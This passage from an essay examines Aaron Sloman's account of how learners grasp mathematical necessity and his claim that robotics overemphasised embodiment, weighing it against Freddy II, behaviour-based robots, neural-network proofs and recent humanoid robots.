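If the wheels are side by side and the left one turns clockwise, the teeth on its right-hand edge move down. The wheels are impenetrable, so those teeth can't pass through the teeth of the other wheel and must push them down too. The wheels are also rigid, so the teeth can't bend, and the whole right-hand wheel has to turn. Its left-hand edge is moving down, so it turns anticlockwise. Sloman added that the wheels must be shaped so that at least one pair of teeth is always in contact, which wouldn't be true if the teeth varied in length.

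The reasoning extends to cases that Sloman didn't discuss. In a flat closed ring of gears, each gear meshes with its two neighbours. Neighbours must turn in opposite directions, so the directions have to alternate all the way round. This works with six gears, but with five, the first and fifth would have to turn the same way, and because they are neighbours, the ring jams. A closed ring can turn only if it has an even number of gears. Someone who understands this knows, without building or imagining the whole ring, that a ring of 1,001 gears will jam.

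A simulation of the five gears would also jam, but watching it jam is different from understanding why. Sloman argued that people can run either a mental model or a physical machine to see what happens, or treat it as a diagram and reason from part to part. For reasoning, the parts needn't have the required properties. Floppy cardboard wheels will do, just as a geometer can use a crooked drawing to prove a theorem about perfectly straight lines. He complained that most robot designers tried only to build machines that discover or recall what happens.

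### Counting and Kant

Sloman drew a similar contrast using counting. A child might learn by experience that pools of water sometimes merge while someone is counting them, and that counting a fixed set of objects in a different order gives the same number. The first fact depends on how water behaves, but the second couldn't have been otherwise.

Suppose a child counts a row of toys, then counts them again with two neighbouring toys swapped in the counting order. Those two toys exchange number words, every other toy keeps its own, and the count ends on the same word. Enough of these swaps can turn any order into any other, so the total never changes. The argument assumes that the child counts each toy once and that the toys don't merge, split or disappear, as pools of liquid can.

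In *A New Approach to Philosophy of Mathematics*, Sloman (2008) complained that most AI learning systems of the time discovered only empirical generalisations, such as statistical ones. He adapted an example from Kant, in which a child learns from experience that the houses in a row come in reverse order on the way back, and later realises that they must. He called such discoveries "toddler theorems". Sloman's *Why (and how) did biological evolution produce mathematicians?* mentions another, that pulling a string tied to a distant toy will straighten the string before it moves the toy.

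Sloman had defended Kant's view of such necessary truths in his thesis, and now hoped that a robot could show how people come to know them. He applied the same idea to causes. The toddler with the gears has learned about causes from regular sequences of events, as Hume thought we do. The older person understands how the structure of the wheels produces the result, which Sloman called a Kantian understanding of causation.

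A philosopher in the tradition of Bertrand Russell could reply that the "must" is only logical. If we define a rigid object as one that keeps its shape, and add the axioms of geometry, a logician can derive the result about gears. Sloman answered that a typical learner recognises the result without being able to prove it in logic. He thought logic itself came from reflecting on which patterns of inference stay valid whatever the subject. His answer explains how people make the discovery but doesn't refute Russell, since a truth discovered with a diagram may still be derivable by logic. It still matters for robot design, because children reach such conclusions before they learn any formal logic.

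Kant thought that space must be Euclidean, but general relativity implies that it isn't exactly so. Sloman's version of Kant's view doesn't require that claim. He called a result inevitable if it follows whenever certain core features of a process stay the same, even if others, such as location, temperature or colour, change.

### Can the body explain necessity?

The best-known embodied theory of mathematics is George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez's *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They argue that people build mathematics from bodily experience through metaphor, starting from a small inborn ability to tell apart groups of one, two or three things. In one basic metaphor, numbers are collections of objects and adding is putting collections together. Combining two piles of apples in either order gives the same pile, and the metaphor carries this over to arithmetic as a + b = b + a.

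This is a plausible account of how children come to understand addition, but it has trouble with the pools of water. Putting one drop of water with another produces one drop, yet nobody concludes that one and one make one. We say that drops are a bad model of addition because they merge. To say that, we must already know which features of a collection matter to arithmetic, and we can't learn that only from the experience of putting things together.

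Lakoff and Núñez could answer that no further necessity needs explaining. In their view, mathematics is stable because people have similar brains and bodies and live in similar surroundings. But an engineer with eight arms and no fingers, who might think about numbers through quite different metaphors, would also find that a ring of five rigid gears jams.

The embodiment researchers Daniel Schwartz and John Black reported in 1996 that people who had to predict how a chain of gears would turn often began by modelling each gear's movement, sometimes with their hands, and then found a rule based on odd and even numbers. The finding supports the idea that the body helps with discovery, but it doesn't explain the difference between trusting the rule because it has worked so far and understanding why it can't fail.

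Enactivists usually start from social practice instead of metaphor. Karim Zahidi and Erik Myin argued in 2016 that infants can respond differently to two things and three things without representing numbers, and that children acquire number concepts later, when they learn shared practices such as counting aloud. An enactivist could borrow an account of necessity from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who suggested that mathematical propositions work like rules. If someone counts the same toys twice and gets five and then six, we say that she miscounted or that the toys changed, because we don't accept both results as correct counts of the same set.

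This explains why we refuse to give up the rule, but it explains less well why the rule is available. A community could change what it calls "five" or "rigid", but no practice it adopted could make five rigid gears turn in a closed ring. It also doesn't explain how a child who was never taught a rule about rings could work out the result for five gears. So neither theory explains how people get from knowing that something always happens to seeing that it must happen, which is the step that interested Sloman most.

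### The missing mechanism

Sloman couldn't explain that step in detail either, but he suggested that it might begin when something in the learner's experience triggers a new way of representing it. The learner then represents solid objects moving in three-dimensional space instead of many separate probabilities linking movements with sensations. If she represents the wheels as rigid and impenetrable, she can't represent their teeth bending or passing through each other, so she can't represent both wheels turning the same way.

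But a child's inability to represent something doesn't make it impossible. A child who couldn't represent bending would be just as certain about soft rubber gears, but wrong. To avoid this mistake, a child also has to recognise that her conclusion depends on rigidity and check whether these particular wheels are rigid. Sloman expected meta-management to do this, but in 2008 he described the analysis of its requirements as research in progress.

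A child learning about rigidity may have to invent the concept to explain why some things bend and others don't. Sloman pointed out that once a learner can introduce concepts that she can't define in terms of old ones, the number of theories she might consider explodes. He suggested that she could narrow the search by using meta-management to identify what she does and doesn't know, but he knew of no AI work that had modelled the process.

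The CoSy team had hoped to try something simpler with PlayMate, its robot for handling objects on a table. The robot would point at a set of objects one after another, ask questions about what it had just done, and perhaps make a discovery about counting. The team never reached that stage because the robot's vision, control of action and memory for events weren't good enough.

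## Did the emphasis on embodiment hold up progress?

Sloman thought robotics as a whole was in a similar position to the PlayMate team, and in the subtitle of his 2009 paper he blamed "the recent over-emphasis on embodiment". This charge combines three claims: that researchers turned away from deliberation, that physical robots forced them to solve too many problems at once, and that progress would otherwise have been faster. Someone could accept the first two and still reject the third, since more work on deliberation might also have produced little progress.

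### Where the attention went

Christensen and colleagues explain in their introduction that the European Commission programme funding CoSy called for "physically instantiated" systems, meaning robots with bodies. Sloman was therefore working under the emphasis he criticised.

Many researchers continued to study deliberation despite the emphasis on embodiment, and some of them built it into robots. In May 1999 NASA's Remote Agent program planned and carried out activities aboard the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. In 2007 Boss, a driverless car from Carnegie Mellon University, won a contest on mock city streets using software that compared whole routes as well as paths for the next stretch of road. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reprints a 1990 passage in which even Brooks wrote that the classical and behaviour-based approaches seemed "somewhat complementary". He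 also wondered whether combining them would give more power.

Engineers gave Remote Agent and Boss the categories they planned with, such as lanes and intersections. Neither project tried to find out how a machine could invent a category or recognize that something must happen. Sloman was therefore right that researchers neglected the abilities that interested him most, but they did not neglect planning in general.

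Behaviour-based robotics also produced robots that worked. Brooks's six-legged Genghis walked over rough ground and followed people. In 2002 iRobot, which Brooks cofounded (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Early Roombas had no map and cleaned by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture, and they sold in the millions. In 2015 iRobot released a model that built a map with a camera, which let it clean in straight rows and resume where it had left off after recharging. Reactive behaviours were enough for a successful product, but a stored representation of the house improved it.

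### Freddy II

In his chapter for Christensen and colleagues, Sloman's main historical example was Freddy II, a robot at the University of Edinburgh, where he had spent a year in the early 1970s. Around 1973, Freddy could assemble a toy car and a toy boat from parts scattered or piled on a table.

Freddy's arm hung from a fixed gantry, and the table moved beneath it in two directions. Robin Popplestone, one of the researchers, recalls in Poplog's *The Versatile Assembly Program* that they dumped the parts into the workspace from a box. According to his colleague Pat Ambler in the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories*, Freddy then looked for a part it could recognise, picked it up and went back for another. If it recognised nothing, it pushed its hand through the pile to break it up and looked again. Once it had found all the parts, it assembled the toys using touch sensors and procedures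 such as "fit peg in hole".

Freddy took about 16 hours to assemble the two toys, partly because it moved so slowly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)*. Sloman recalled that 384 kilobytes of memory was a luxury at the time, and that a computer could need several minutes to find the outlines in one image. Freddy therefore couldn't use its camera to guide its hand during a movement. Yet Sloman claimed, without saying which abilities he meant, that recent robots still lacked some of Freddy's abilities even though many of the necessary components had improved enormously.

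The comparison is embarrassing for robotics, but it's poor evidence against embodiment. Freddy had a body and relied on touch to fit the parts together. It also did little of the deliberating, since people worked out how to build the car, and Freddy found the pieces and followed the program. Ambler, Popplestone and colleagues reported in *A Versatile System for Computer-Controlled Assembly* (1975) that a new task required an hour or two of showing Freddy the parts and a day or two of programming the assembly.

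The timing also weakens Sloman's argument. British funding for AI shrank after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, more than a decade before Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture. Brooks's work can't explain why nobody built on Freddy in those years.

The Freddy project supports Sloman's complaint that researchers underestimate requirements. The team wanted the robot to do a few tasks much as a five-year-old would. According to National Museums Scotland, they found that they had underestimated how intelligent a child is. When they taught Freddy to put scattered pieces into a box, it tried to tidy away the box as well.

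### Too many problems at once

Sloman also had a practical objection to physical robots. In the 2009 paper he argued that it was still too difficult to use them to make significant progress on the neglected problems, because researchers had to solve too many different problems at once. PlayMate's unfinished experiment on counting is a good example.

Turing had reached a similar conclusion in 1948. Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that Turing thought the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery, but decided that this was too hard with the technology of the day. Oren Etzioni made a similar argument in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a reply to Brooks's earlier work. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but pointed out that an operating system or a database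 is a real environment too. An agent that works there costs much less to build and test.

The Freddy team, by contrast, thought that using a real robot would be easier than simulating the world, as Ambler recalls in *Robot memories*. That was reasonable in 1970, when computers had difficulty processing a single image, but it became less so as computers improved.

Later events support Sloman on this point. Much of the recent improvement in robots comes from models that were trained on language and images from the internet before roboticists connected them to arms and hands. But those models came from large neural networks, a great deal of data and fast processors, not from the careful study of requirements that Sloman recommended.

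This makes it hard to believe that the emphasis on embodiment was the main obstacle. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two graphics processors. It got about 15 per cent of the pictures wrong in a standard contest, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Nobody in 1990 had that many labelled photographs or processors that fast, whatever their view of embodiment. Brooks gives a smaller example. The grippers he used in the 1970s were much like those his company sold forty years later, except that the later ones could have a camera to guide them to an object. The computing power needed for this would have made the product too expensive in the 1970s.

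Sloman himself offered other explanations for the slow progress. In their introduction, he, Christensen and their colleagues attributed it partly to the division of AI into narrow specialisms such as vision, planning and language. In his own chapter, he regretted that CoSy had to produce publications and demonstrations every year, and suggested that 10 or 15 years of funding might have made a difference. These problems would have affected a project without robots too. Sloman may well have been right that robotics neglected important questions, but he gave no good reason to think that paying attention to them would have produced answers sooner.

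### A proof without a body

By December 2026, AI systems without bodies were doing mathematics at the highest level. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

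This supports Sloman's view that a system can reason about mathematics without a body or any knowledge of where it is. It also counts heavily against the premise that all cognition concerns sensorimotor interaction, unless a defender denies that finding such a proof is cognition, which would be hard to accept.

A better reply is that Claude learned from text written by people with bodies. Alpöge also guided its approach until near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof therefore doesn't show that mathematics could have arisen in a world without bodies. Sloman's argument from people born without limbs had a similar weakness. But if a machine can get what it needs from text, researchers don't have to give it hands before it can do mathematics, which is all his practical claim requires.

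The proof is less welcome to Sloman in another way, because he had hoped that a robot would learn mathematics as he thought children do, by playing with objects and then noticing what must be true of them. Claude learned it without first playing with objects.

### Neural networks and necessity

It also conflicts with what Sloman later wrote about neural networks. In 2011 he began the Meta-Morphogenesis project, inspired by Turing's work on how chemical patterns form in living things. The project aims to trace how evolution produced new kinds of information processing, including whatever enabled ancient mathematicians to discover geometry. In *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* (2017), Sloman argued that learning from statistics can't lead to such discoveries, because necessity and impossibility aren't degrees of probability. A network given measurements of many triangles might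 find that their angles add up to about 180 degrees, but it couldn't establish that this must be true of every triangle.

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the difference. It states that all the zeros of a certain kind lie on one line, for a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Computers have checked more than ten trillion of these zeros and found every one on the line. Mathematicians still want a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros and a single one elsewhere would make the hypothesis false.

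Sloman was right that counting cases isn't enough. But in *Can Digital Computers Support Ancient Mathematical Consciousness?* (2018) he went further and claimed that trainable neural networks "cannot even express the idea of something being impossible". This doesn't follow from the way they learn. A network can learn from examples how to construct an argument, and the argument can cover cases nobody has examined. For example, Claude helped to find a proof that no zero of that kind lies off the line, which is a statement of impossibility.

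Sloman's claim about what networks can express was wrong, even if no one should trust 17 million lines of a network's reasoning without a proof checker. He might answer that Lean deserves the credit, since he had made an exception for AI systems based on logic. Lean does guarantee that each step follows, but it can only check an argument that has already been found, and a neural network and a mathematician did most of the work of finding this one.

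He also wondered whether digital computers could reproduce ancient geometrical reasoning at all, or whether that reasoning might depend on chemical processes in the brain. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because he was asking how people reason as well as which theorems they can prove.

### Does a formal proof show spatial insight?

Programs have proved theorems in geometry since the 1960s, but *Can Digital Computers Support Ancient Mathematical Consciousness?* explains why they didn't satisfy Sloman. The programs usually start from axioms in modern logic and represent points by numerical coordinates, neither of which the ancient Greeks had.

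His favourite alternative was a proof from Mary Pardoe, a teacher, who told him she had discovered it around 1970. A pencil lies along one side of a triangle and turns about the corner, through the angle inside the triangle, until it lies along the next side. It then slides to the next corner and turns in the same way, and does so again at the third. The pencil is now back on the first side but points the other way, so the three angles add up to half a turn. Sloman later learned that Bernhard Friedrich Thibaut had published this proof in 1809.

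It's a lovely proof, but it relies on an unstated assumption that sliding the pencil along a side doesn't change its direction. This is true on a flat surface but not on a globe. A triangle on a globe can run from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back up to the pole. Its three right angles add up to 270 degrees, yet a pencil that goes round it also ends up reversed. Someone may feel certain of the result without noticing that it depends on the surface being flat. A formal proof would have to state the assumption, although it might give the reader much less idea of why the angles add up as they do.

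Newer programs can get closer to Euclid's methods. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trieu Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests extra points to add to a figure and a second program works out what follows from rules about lines, angles and circles. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it reasons with written statements about figures, and it still does not get from seeing a moving pencil to understanding the theorem.

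Sloman also asked how we know that a triangle and a circle can't have exactly seven boundary points in common. A straight line meets a circle at most twice, and a triangle has three sides, so six is the limit. A language model can give this argument in words, but it may have read something similar, so its answer doesn't show whether it can work out spatial relations from what it sees.

Sihan Yang, Runsen Xu and colleagues tested this more directly in *MMSI-Bench* (2025). Six researchers in three-dimensional vision spent more than 300 hours writing 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures they chose from over 120,000. Answering requires combining several views of a scene, for example to work out where one object is relative to another when no single picture shows both. People answered 97 per cent correctly. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored about 40 per cent, compared with the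 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. Common mistakes included failing to match the same object across pictures and reconstructing the scene wrongly.

These scores are from May 2025 and are little guide to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. They do show that a model could be good at mathematics, as o3 already was, and still bad at a task most people find easy. The test also can't detect the insight Sloman wanted to explain, because a model could learn to locate every object correctly without understanding why an arrangement is impossible.

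### A slow model and a fast controller

Some recent robots combine mechanisms that work at different speeds, which at first sight resembles Sloman's proposal. *Helix* (2025), from the American robot company Figure, describes one such system, which uses two neural networks to control a humanoid robot's upper body.

The larger network, System 2, has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. It began as a model trained on text and images from the internet. Seven to nine times a second, it takes in the robot's camera images, the state of its body and an instruction in ordinary language, and produces a list of numbers that summarises what the robot should do. System 1, with only 80 million parameters, combines these numbers with the latest images and adjusts the arms, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It can correct the robot's grip while System 2 is still processing the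 scene. In one demonstration, two robots put away groceries they hadn't seen before, handing some of them to each other.

As in Sloman's architecture, the two parts run at the same time and both have access to perception. System 1 fits his reactive layer well. System 2 is harder to place, because being slower or understanding language doesn't make a mechanism deliberative, and Figure didn't describe System 2 as comparing the consequences of possible actions. A network might make such comparisons internally, but the list of numbers it passes on doesn't show whether it did. Figure also didn't describe anything like meta-management.

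Helix is therefore weak evidence that robotics has returned to the deliberation Sloman thought it had neglected. It better supports studying some problems away from robots, since System 2 learned much about groceries before it had any connection to a robot.

### The case for bodies

Tony Prescott and Stuart Wilson of the University of Sheffield still think that robots are essential to understanding minds. Their 2023 paper, *Understanding brain functional architecture through robotics*, reviews robots used to test theories of the brain, and argues that future models should combine several kinds of mechanism and be consistent with what biologists know about brains. Their university reported that they believe systems like ChatGPT are unlikely to think as people do without bodies, however large their networks and training data become.

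The Riemann proof doesn't refute this, because Prescott and Wilson were concerned with thinking that resembles ours, and a machine might reach the same theorem by a very different route. Their argument is less opposed to Sloman's than it sounds. Like him, they see the brain as a layered control system that evolution built up, and he never denied that robots could be useful for testing such ideas. They disagree mainly about whether a machine must be connected to the world before it can think as we do.

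Brooks has conceded a good deal on language. He writes that language models succeeded without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need, and that this astonished most researchers, including him. Their success is a problem for the symbol-grounding theory that Sloman opposed.

Brooks hasn't made the same concession about hands. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, he observes that "embodied AI", the subject of his whole career, is now fashionable. But he thinks many of the companies pursuing it are making a mistake in hoping that humanoid robots will become dexterous by learning from videos of people at work, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel. He argues that learning worked for speech partly because engineers already knew how to process sound in a way that kept what a listener needs. His colleague Benjie Holson points out that even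 when a person operates a robot to show it what to do, the operator gets little information about force and the robot has almost no sense of touch. Holson estimated that robots trained this way are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to do up a button.

Brooks therefore dismissed the idea that humanoid robots would match people at manual work within decades as "pure fantasy thinking", and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the same view in February 2026. His argument is good evidence that hands are hard to imitate, but not that thinking depends on having them. In 1990 Brooks expected reason to be fairly simple once a machine could move about and react, but machines could prove theorems before they could reliably button a shirt.

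Newer robots have already weakened Brooks's case about dexterity. Holson had proposed a set of household tasks as an Olympics for humanoids. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that its robots could do several of them, including turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robots had simple two-fingered grippers and learned mainly from demonstrations, an approach Brooks had doubted would work. But they needed extra training for each task, which fits his complaint that robot skills don't generalise well. They also couldn't turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside.

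Figure has meanwhile begun giving its robots the sense of touch they lacked. Helix 02, introduced in January 2026, uses fingertip sensors and palm cameras, and adds a third network that keeps the robot balanced. Figure showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes without human help. If robot hands turn out to need touch, Brooks will have been right about that but too pessimistic about how soon they would get it.
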